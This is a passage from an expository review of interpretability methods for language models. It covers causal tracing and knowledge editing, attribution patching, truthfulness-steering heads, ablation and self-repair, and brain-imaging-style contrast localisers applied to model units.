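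The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and all the others, and there was little left for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also holds for success on reworded prompts, a measure with more room to vary. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in that measure, and tracing raised this to 30.3%.

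Hase and colleagues found that tracing was no more useful for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They tested these facts separately because most facts may be spread over so many layers that any edit reaches part of them. They counted a fact as concentrated if at most three layers besides the peak had an effect at least half as large as the peak's, and only 74 of the 652 facts qualified.

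They also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in rewrite scores. It did best when the task most resembled tracing, with the model fine-tuned to give the true answer even though its input contained the noise. They repeated the comparison with a form of ablation, setting MLP outputs to zero, and got the same negative result.

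Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the subject's last token. They argue that tracing addresses where the model's representations carry a fact during a run, which is a different question from where an edit will best change the answer. A strong edit at one layer might override information that many other layers supply. They summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

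This interpretation fits the evidence, and the conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact already implied part of it. If the conjecture is true, a successful edit to a middle layer is no evidence that the layer stored the fact before the edit. Hase and colleagues found that edits also succeed well outside the middle layers. ROME therefore supports the claim that editing a layer can control what the model outputs, but adds little support for the claim that the layer held the original fact.

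### Windows, gradients and weights in 2026

The experiments above used GPT-2 models from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, so their findings should now count as historical results about small models. Researchers still restore windows of layers, as in *Circuit-Diff*, but some recent papers interpret the results more cautiously.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, studied how two models that process both images and text read values from bar charts. They edited a chart so that the correct answer changed, for instance by swapping two entries in its legend. They then copied hidden states from the run on the original chart into the run on the edited one to recover the original answer. Recovery from the legend faded in earlier layers than recovery from the height of the bar. Copying states in windows of two or four layers produced more recovery, which they attribute simply to replacing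 more states, but did not change this order. They use the windows to check the single-layer result and draw no conclusion from the extra recovery.

Their windows also work differently from those in GPT-2 XL. Because a hidden state is a running total, restoring it in one layer overwrites any earlier restoration at the same token. Any gain from a longer window must come from other tokens that use the restored states in between. With MLP outputs, each restored layer adds its own contribution to the total.

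Cost is a larger obstacle than window size in current models. Exact activation patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers usually screen components first with attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. If $M$ is the score for the output, $a$ a component's activation and $\delta$ the change that patching would make to it, the true effect and its estimate are

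$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the output changes at its initial rate all the way along $\delta$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error that results when the rate changes. The largest part of this error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, which describe how the gradient changes.

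This curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature from the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it. In GPT-2, attribution patching ranked one attention head 27th on the task of choosing between two names, but exact patching ranked it 7th. An error in a component's score can therefore come from layers that the score was not meant to measure.

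The correction either computes the missing term with one extra backward pass or divides the change into several smaller steps and corrects each. It works much better on some tasks than on others. The table gives the average error for the five most important components before and after a five-step correction, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected |
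|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing between two names | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two names | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 56.9% |

Across five models, the errors on factual recall ranged from 42% to 69% before correction and from 32% to 64% after it. The corruption was harsher on these tasks, since Zhang and Wang replaced a word with a random token instead of swapping names. But they also used random tokens on a task about comparing numbers, where the correction cut the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 19.5% to 6.5%. Gradient-based maps of where a model recalls facts therefore deserve particular caution, even after correction.

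The correction also leaves out the joint effects that Zhang and Nanda measured. To second order, patching several components together has the effect

$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} \approx \sum_i \Delta_i + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The second sum contains the interactions between pairs of components. Zhang and Wang correct each $\Delta_i$ but do not estimate the interactions, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

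Even an exact score for a component's activation might not show which weights store what a model has learned, because a component can score highly by collecting or amplifying a signal that other components produced. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish components that store learning from those that collect or amplify signals. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, one before and one after training to follow instructions, and copied the weights of one attention head or neuron from the later model into the earlier one, keeping the input the same. They then measured how far the copied weights moved the earlier model's internal state towards the one the later model forms when it receives an instruction.

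For an instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. The early neurons did better on both tests. When Sun and colleagues looked for the neurons that feed the top 20 heads, they found an average overlap of about 51% with the neurons that weight patching identified. This suggests that the heads gather a signal that the early neurons help produce.

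The finer method showed that those neurons, like the layers, worked as a group. Removing a fairly small set of them could make performance collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

Sun and colleagues studied instructions about format, such as avoiding commas, so their results do not show where facts are stored. Applying their method to a fact would require two otherwise similar models, only one of which had learned the fact. Training a model on a new fact could create such a pair, but this might not resemble how models learn facts from ordinary text. The distinction between producing information and passing it on still matters for causal tracing, because restoring a layer's activations cannot by itself show which of the two the layer did.

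### Newer tests of where facts are stored

Many researchers still regard MLPs as the place where language models store facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes earlier studies, including work on editing, as "strong empirical evidence that MLPs act as a locus of factual storage". The results of Hase and colleagues weaken the evidence from editing, since edits also work at layers where tracing finds little sign of stored facts.

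Newer tracing studies support a role for MLPs but indicate that the location is not the same in all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) examined 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, because most earlier evidence came from GPT models. It confirmed that early-layer MLPs play a key part in recalling facts in the GPT-based models.

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to models that answer spoken prompts. The MLPs with the largest effects were in the middle layers of the language model, much as in GPT-2 XL. But restoring hidden states in the part of the model that processes sound also had strong effects, especially around its layers 25 to 31. The study concludes that both parts carry factual information.

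An MLP's role may also change with depth. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested the MLP in layer 11 of a language model on 160 factual prompts from 15 categories. It mostly amplified answers that the model already favoured and retrieved few by itself, succeeding only 11% of the time even where the context left very few possible answers. The paper explains the difference from earlier findings by the fact that middle-layer MLPs act before the correct answer ranks first, when promoting it makes more difference. Evidence that some MLPs help to recall facts therefore does not show that every MLP does.

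Other researchers have looked for individual neurons instead of layers. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models from five families for neurons that respond to one particular person or thing, and found candidates in the early layers of all seven. The same neurons responded to a name's aliases, misspellings and translations. The study also tested whether suppressing the neurons impaired recall and whether activating them restored it. This causal evidence was strongest in the model it studied most closely and weaker in the other six.

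## Truthfulness attributed to a few attention heads

Researchers have also treated successful edits to attention heads, which are much smaller than layers, as evidence of where a function is located. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made language models answer more truthfully by changing the output of a few dozen heads, and suggested that a subset of heads plays "an outsized role" in truthfulness. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the experiment with better edits and found that editing randomly chosen heads often worked just as well.

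### From a probe to an edit

Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. Their main model, LLaMA-7B, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. A head's output for each token is a list $x$ of 128 numbers. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output at the end of the answer:

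$$p(\text{true}) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x)$$

The best head's probe classified 83.3% of the validation answers correctly, while many others did no better than guessing. Choosing the best of 1,024 probes favours lucky ones, but with nearly 1,200 validation examples, chance alone would hardly raise a useless probe's accuracy above 60%. A single probe trained on all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so one head carries almost all the information about truth that a probe of this kind could find in the whole set, though other heads may carry the same information.

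They then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and edited the best ones while the model wrote its answers, adding a fixed vector to each head's output at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,u$$

The direction $u$ points from the head's average output for false answers to its average for true ones, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along $u$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. After trying a range of settings, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$. Wang and Veitch used 16 heads in their replication.

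The main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the edit raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The model's score depended on the direction used for the edit. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without an edit and 31.2% with random directions. Using each probe's own direction $\theta$ gave 34.8%, and using the difference between the average activations for true and false answers gave 42.3%. The direction that best separated true answers from false ones was therefore not the best one for changing what the model wrote. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand what the edit does inside the model.

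### The 128 numbers in a head

Probe accuracy gives each head one score. Like the score for a window of layers, it does not show which of the 128 numbers in the head matter, and the edit shifts all of them together.

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested some of these numbers separately. They took one head in layer 27 of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and measured the model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

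| Edit to the head | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.52% |
| Inference-time intervention on all 128 dimensions | 71.56% |
| A newer method, also on the whole head | 73.70% |
| Dimension 84 alone | 74.53% |

Editing other single dimensions lowered accuracy. Editing four helpful dimensions together worked better than editing dimension 84 alone, and also editing two harmful ones made the result worse. The modest gain from editing the whole head therefore combined helpful and harmful effects.

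Dimension 84 was the best of about 32 tested, so some of its lead may be due to chance. In an example whose answer was "yes", strengthening it made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If strengthening it has this effect on every question, it could raise accuracy by offsetting a bias toward "no", without making the model better at distinguishing questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no".

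Nor is dimension 84 necessarily a natural unit. A head's output $x$ reaches the residual stream through a matrix $W_O$, with no nonlinear step in between. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_O\,x = (W_O R^{-1})(R\,x)$$

Someone could therefore mix a head's 128 dimensions together and adjust the weights on either side to compensate. The model's behaviour would not change, but "dimension 84" would be a different quantity. MLP neurons cannot be mixed this way, because each passes through its own nonlinear function. Feng and colleagues showed that directions within a head have different effects, which would remain true after any such mixing.

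Choosing single dimensions instead of whole heads does not always help. Li and colleagues compared their 48 heads with an equal number of separate dimensions, chosen by the size of their weights in the joint probe. The combined score was 39.2% for the separate dimensions and 42.3% for the heads, and editing the separate dimensions disturbed the model's predictions far more. Editing every head gave a combined score of 35.4%.

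### Random heads with better edits

Wang and Veitch first strengthened the case for the chosen heads. They edited the 16 heads in Alpaca with the highest probe accuracy, then edited 16 random sets of 16 heads by the same method at a range of strengths. Editing the chosen heads worked much better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and editing the random sets often had no noticeable effect.

But the comparison was weakened by using the same activations to choose the heads and to set the directions of the edits. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, its estimated direction will be mostly noise, so the edit may fail even if a better edit to the same head would have worked.

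They therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They trained the edit to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones, up to a limit that keeps the model from changing too much. For a layer whose heads together produce the output $o$, the edit changes the residual stream $r$ to

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h\,b_h$$

where $S$ is the set of heads to edit, $W_h$ is the matrix that carries head $h$'s output into the residual stream, and $b_h$ is the vector added to that output. Training finds both $b_h$ and $a$, which sets the strength for each token.

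As a benchmark, they trained the same kind of edit with all 1,024 heads available, and it achieved an almost perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the original intervention. Optimised edits to the 16 chosen heads came close to this benchmark, but optimised edits to random sets of 16 often did just as well, including sets that had seemed useless under the original method. The chosen heads' result was therefore weaker evidence of their importance than it first seemed.

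Editing 16 heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch sampled 24 heads and optimised an edit to each one alone. Five were about as effective as the benchmark, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 21% of the 1,024 heads would work, or roughly 210, although a sample of 24 is compatible with anything from about 70 to 430. At 21%, a random set of 16 would contain at least one such head about 98% of the time, which may be why the random sets did so well. The other 19 heads were less effective, so the choice of head matters when only one is edited, but probe accuracy was a poor guide to that choice.

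These edits are not entirely local. Wang and Veitch restricted $b$ to the chosen heads but describe no restriction on $a$, so the strength of an edit can depend on the output of every head in the layer. An edit applied through a random head could therefore respond to something relevant in the neighbouring heads. This makes "one head is enough" too strong, but it doesn't restore the original claim, since the edit still controls the answers through a head with low probe accuracy.

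The chosen heads still had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the test compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Optimised edits to them scored slightly higher than edits to random heads, though the gap was smaller than with the original edits. A model can rank a true answer above a false one and still write something else, so the chosen heads may matter more for how the model ranks answers than for what it writes. Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence of a location, even for the ranking.

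### What a successful edit supports

The experiment undermines the inference from "an edit here controls truthfulness" to "truthfulness is located here". It doesn't undermine the probe results, because a head can carry information about truth even if editing other heads changes the answers just as well. Hase and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between where tracing locates facts and where editing them works.

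This evidence also does not show that truthfulness has no location in the model's ordinary computation. Wang and Veitch go too far when they suggest that it "does not appear to be localizable". Training can find a vector that produces truthful answers when a head adds it to the residual stream, even if that head never produces such a vector without the edit. To find out what the unedited model relies on, experimenters would have to disrupt the model's own signals and check whether it gives fewer truthful answers.

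Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu did something similar with a simpler task in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In one MLP neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two neurons in each of the other models, they replaced the neuron's activation with its activation for the opposite statement. This reduced the model's preference for the correct verdict by 52.7% to 56.6%.

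These figures overstate the neurons' share. Substituting every activation in this way would reverse the verdict completely, a fall of 200% on the same scale, so the neurons account for a little over a quarter of the full effect. That is still a large share for one or two neurons. Because the model produces the substituted values itself, the result is evidence that an ordinary computation can depend heavily on a small part of the model. However, the result concerns the choice between the words "true" and "false", and the heads in the 2023 study may do something else.

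Correctly locating a function in a model may not be enough to control it. Models doing multi-step mathematics sometimes write one wrong plus or minus sign and get everything else right. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) traced such signs through five models and found that the preference for the written sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting a single direction from the residual stream corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in new integration problems. The same method corrected almost none in Phi-4, although the preference peaked just as late in that model.

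The difference seems to come from how many layers write the sign. About 15 layers do so in Phi-4, where the written sign led the alternative by a much larger margin than in the other models. A late peak can therefore come from a few decisive layers or from a broad band of them. Agarwal and colleagues also tried random directions and edits to other layers, and neither had an effect, so the effect of their successful edits was at least specific to the direction and the layers.

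Researchers still draw conclusions about location from edits. *Steer2Edit* (2026) found that its best edits for truthfulness and safety changed a few attention heads, while those for efficient reasoning changed MLP neurons across many layers. It concluded that "different behavioral properties are encoded in distinct component types". The pattern shows where edits made with one method were useful. Supporting a claim about encoding would require comparing them with equally well optimised edits to other components.

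### When removing a head changes little

Ablation tests more directly whether the model relies on a head, but it can mislead in the opposite direction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. They compared the fall in the answer's score with the layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer's output raises that score without passing through later layers. They expected ablation to lower the score by at least the direct effect, since it also deprives later layers of information, but for most layers and prompts the score fell by less.

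In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's score, then lowered it less. Together, these changes only partly compensated for the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect after ablating single heads in several families of models. They measured it as

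$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where the first term is the change in the correct token's score and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the score even rose after the ablation. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the model's final rescaling step. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains.

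Terms such as "self-repair" suggest that other parts respond to the damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition is already there in the intact model. They changed the signal in their true-or-false neurons by degrees, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to its value for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much a later part $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. A backup that switched on after damage should stay at its resting level until the signal became weak enough. Instead, the contributions followed a nearly straight line:

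$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A part with a negative slope gives the verdict more support as the signal weakens. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at values in between.

This changes the meaning of the example from Rushing and Nanda. Suppose the head adds 0.5 to the score directly and also drives a later neuron that subtracts 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by 0.2. That drop correctly measures how much the output depends on the head, and no backup has taken over, but it is less than half of the head's direct contribution.

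Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task, at a single answer token. They also tested GPT-2 small on choosing between two names. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach fitted the same law, all with negative slopes. Other tasks may still have real backups.

Layers often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means no relation. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it.

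Ahmad and colleagues found opposing heads in GPT-2 even though the pattern was absent there, so this correction is not the only source of compensation. Where this correction does occur, a probe or a direct-effect score taken at one layer can pick up a signal that the next layer partly removes.

### Heads that do several jobs

Ablating a head can also cause damage largely unrelated to the function under study. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that if a head has several functions, ablating it shows that the head matters but not which of those functions matters.

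A single attention head can serve several functions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research on "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2" and also help with acronyms, copying and judging which number is greater. A function can also be split between heads. When He and colleagues trained a replacement for a model's attention layers out of thousands of simpler parts, about a quarter of those parts corresponded to work that the original model had spread over several heads.

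Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) examined a head of GPT-2 small that earlier work had described as copying names to the end of a sentence. In *Beyond Components*, they split its weights into separate directions by singular value decomposition, which avoids the arbitrary choice of dimensions described above. One direction separated names from actions, giving "Mary" a positive value and "went" a negative one. Another responded strongly to names wherever they appeared, and a third picked out the first token of the text. Across the whole model, about 9% of such directions were enough for 70% accuracy on the task, compared with 79% for the full model. But they did not establish what each direction causes, so its label is an interpretation of when it is active.

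*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence from a smaller model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues divided the model's weights into simple pieces that could span several heads. None of the pieces that determine where heads attend lay entirely within one head. By the usual test, one head in this model is a "previous-token head", but it gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. It also contributes to the model's attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. Removing one of the pieces sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had given them much attention.

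Some behaviours do fit within heads. For example, He and colleagues note that induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time, is mostly carried out by single heads. By contrast, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tested whether a vision model's activity, or its influence on the output, is concentrated in particular heads. The concentration was only slightly greater than for random groups of dimensions, and the difference was well within the variation between images.

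## Language and reasoning units found with a brain-imaging contrast

A model's architecture defines some groups of units, such as layers and attention heads. Researchers can also define their own groups by measuring every unit in a model and keeping those that respond most to one kind of input. This method comes from brain imaging, where neuroscientists call it a contrast localiser. Kanwisher and colleagues used one that compared responses to faces and objects to find the face area separately in each person.

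### Sentences and nonwords

To find the areas that process language, researchers usually compare brain responses to sentences and to lists of invented words. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*. Participants read twelve-word sentences and lists of twelve pronounceable nonwords, such as "prell" and "pome", at 450 milliseconds per item. Both tasks involve reading strings of letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so voxels that respond more to the sentences probably help to process meaning, grammar or both.

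The researchers then define each participant's language areas. They start from five broad zones where earlier participants showed the same difference, and within each zone they keep the 10% of the new participant's voxels that respond most reliably to the contrast. In 24 people, a faster version with 200 milliseconds per word found the areas in a single run of about three and a half minutes.

### Two areas inside Broca's area

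In 1861 Paul Broca announced that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech. Researchers have since disagreed about whether Broca's area, a region of that lobe, is specialised for language, because studies have also linked it to working memory and the control of attention. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, argued that some parts of the area are specialised for language and others contribute to many kinds of task.

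The researchers scanned 40 people and analysed each one separately. Within Broca's area, they looked for voxels that responded more to sentences than to nonwords, and for voxels that responded more to nonwords. Participants had to remember what they read, which is harder with nonwords, so the second set should include tissue that responds to mental effort in general. Between 13 and 16 participants also did each of six other tasks, all of which had an easier and a harder version.

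At least 90% of participants had both kinds of voxel, lying next to each other. The table gives some of the results for the front part of Broca's area, as percentage changes in the BOLD signal.

| Comparison | Language-selective voxels | General-purpose voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences minus nonwords | 0.35 | −0.38 |
| Harder minus easier arithmetic | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Harder minus easier spatial memory | −0.33 | 0.46 |
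| Harder minus easier verbal memory | −0.04 | 0.11 |

Fedorenko and colleagues measured the sentence effect in a run that they had not used to choose the voxels. The division was less clear further back in the brain, where the language voxels also responded more to the harder versions of the verbal memory task and the Stroop task, in which people have to suppress an automatic response. Both effects were 0.28, compared with 0.32 for sentences over nonwords.

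### How averaging over people merges the areas

In many participants, the language area had general-purpose tissue on either side, and its exact position varied from person to person. Suppose that four people each have five points along a strip of cortex, and that each kind of tissue responds as in the table above. L marks language tissue and G marks general-purpose tissue.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
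|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | L | L | G | G | G |
| Person B | G | L | L | G | G |
| Person C | G | G | L | L | G |
| Person D | G | G | G | L | L |
| Average, sentences minus nonwords | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| Average, harder minus easier arithmetic | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Everyone in this example has an area that prefers sentences, but no point on the average map does, and all five points on that map seem to respond to difficult arithmetic. If the researcher averages each person's own L points, the result shows a language area with a sentence effect of 0.35 and almost no response to arithmetic. Smaller voxels would not have helped, because the mixing comes from averaging across people.

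Real brains line up better than this, and group maps do show language areas, though usually blurred. *The Extended Language Network*, which used data from 772 people, explains that a fixed set of template voxels will include some that do not respond to language in a given person, and perhaps some that belong to the nearby general-purpose network. The unresponsive voxels lower the set's response to sentences, and those from the general-purpose network raise its response to a memory task.

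Analysing people individually removes only this source of mixing. Each voxel in Fedorenko and colleagues' study still held hundreds of thousands of neurons, and they also smoothed the images. Their result is good evidence that Broca's area is not uniform, but it does not show that single cells in the language part respond only to language. A response in an area also does not show that the task depends on that area. According to the title of *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, the language areas can respond to a task that people can do without them. Bulut (2023), in *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, still found no consensus on whether Broca's area is specific to language.

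### The same test in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the sentence contrast to 18 language models. They ran 240 sentences and 240 nonword lists through each model and recorded the residual stream after every layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, so they counted 131,072 units in it. For each unit they calculated

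$$t = \frac{\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}}{\sqrt{s_{+}^2/n_{+} + s_{-}^2/n_{-}}}$$

where $\bar a_{+}$ and $\bar a_{-}$ are the unit's average activation for sentences and for nonwords, $s_{+}$ and $s_{-}$ are the standard deviations, and $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of stimuli. The units with the highest t-values are the model's "language units".

Unlike a brain scanner, this procedure records every unit separately, so opposite responses in two units cannot cancel. But the researchers select and ablate the units as a set. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the top 1% of units is 1,310 units, and the ablation gives one score for all of them.

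AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated units in ten of the models by setting them to zero, and compared the damage with the damage from ablating the same number of randomly chosen units. They used three collections of language tests, two of them mainly about grammar. The results below are their published scores, averaged over the tests and the ten models.

| Share of units ablated | Language units | Random units |
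|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.125% | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 70.9% |

The loss is large and appears in every model, although the smallest ablation lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by less than 2. With 1% of its language units ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". It completed the sentence correctly after a random ablation of the same size.

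A stricter control would have chosen random units whose usual activations matched those of the language units, because zeroing a large value disturbs the model more than zeroing a small one. Zeroing a unit of the residual stream also erases everything earlier layers had written there, so the language units may matter partly because much of the model's information passes through them.

The experiment provides much better evidence that the model depends on its language units than that those units are specific to language. The units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, as human language areas do. But AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand any question in words, so it fails at everything. In contrast, people whose brain damage is confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others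 think.

Small sets of language units predicted activity in people's language areas better than random sets did, but the difference was no longer reliable when the sets contained 1% of the units.

### Weaker results for mathematics and social reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted two other localisers from brain imaging. For the Multiple Demand network, which responds to difficult tasks of many kinds, they compared 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 sums using numbers up to 20. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or record. They then ablated the top 1% of units in ten models trained to follow instructions.

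On MATH, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, the average score was 37.5% before ablation, 34.3% after ablating the selected units and 35.7% after ablating random ones. On ToMi, a test about where characters believe an object is, the corresponding scores were 64.9%, 60.0% and 60.1%. AlKhamissi and colleagues saw signs of units specialised for mathematics in three models and for theory of mind in four. In Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 50.65% to 17.75% whether they ablated the selected units or random ones.

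Some models performed near chance even before ablation. Falcon-7B, for example, scored 24.75% on MATH, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Ablation therefore can't show which units such a model needs for mathematics.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, ranging from 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. They used six benchmarks, three of theory of mind and three of mathematics or visual reasoning. They ablated the top 1% of units and 15 random sets, and added a second control by ablating the bottom 1%, the units with the lowest t-values. Ablating the top units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the bottom units did significantly more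 harm than ablating the top units or random ones.

A unit's t-value measures how reliably its activation is higher on hard sums than on easy ones, rather than how active it is overall. A unit that averages 5 on both has a t-value of zero, while one that averages 1 on hard sums and 2 on easy ones has a negative t-value. Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active and call the damage from ablating them unexpected, but these are the units whose activation is most reliably higher on easy sums, and a model may well need them for a mathematics test. Activations can also be negative. As Jamaa and colleagues write the formula, a unit that goes from −3 on easy sums to −6 on hard ones ranks near the bottom, although it responds more strongly to the hard sums. Units with t-values near zero would have been a better control.

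Their other result is harder to explain away. Ablating the units from the arithmetic localiser reduced scores on all three theory-of-mind tests more than ablating the units from the theory-of-mind localiser did. If the two localisers had found units specific to each ability, ablating the theory-of-mind units should have reduced those scores more. Many of the arithmetic units may instead be important for reading a question and choosing an answer. Calling them "mathematics units" because they respond to hard sums would be a form of reverse inference.

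Three features of these localisers could have produced such results. First, both sides of the arithmetic contrast require arithmetic, so the comparison excludes units that help equally with easy and hard sums. The remaining units may have more to do with the size of the numbers than with arithmetic.

The theory-of-mind contrast also has only ten stories in each set. The procedure always selects 1% of units, however weak their preference. With this few stories, about 1% of units would have a t-value above 2.55 by chance even if none of them distinguished the two kinds of story. In a brain, researchers can restrict the search to regions that responded in earlier participants, but they have no such map of the units in a new model.

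The two localisers that worked poorly kept the units separate but averaged each unit's activations over all the tokens in a prompt. If a unit's activation rises by 10 at one decisive word in a 100-token story, its average rises by only 0.1. The language localiser used only the final token.

### Units for grammar

A contrast can identify units for much narrower functions when the stimuli are numerous and closely matched. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. They selected the 1% of residual-stream units whose activation at the last token was most reliably larger for the grammatical sentences.

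To check that the selection was stable, the researchers split the pairs in half and localised the units separately with each half. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% for random sets. When they gave arbitrary labels to grammatical sentences and repeated the procedure, the overlap was also about 1%.

They then chose units using one half of the pairs, ablated them, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. Much of this average came from Gemma-3-4B, which lost 20.91 points, and Mistral-7B, which lost 12.72. The other five models lost 3.9 on average, and one of them, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, lost only 0.76. Phenomena with more stable units did not show larger losses. A unit can therefore respond to a grammatical error every time without contributing much to the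 model's preference for the correct sentence, although later layers may have compensated for part of the loss.

The size of the ablated set also matters. Ablating 5% of units caused an average loss of 15.17 points for the selected units and 12.72 for random ones. An ablation that large does so much general damage to the model that the result is weak evidence about which units the grammar depends on.

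The sets of units for different phenomena had little in common, except among phenomena that involve agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject ("the keys are") or a determiner to its noun ("these men"). Overlap between different types of agreement was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. In Gemma-3-4B, languages with more similar grammar also shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

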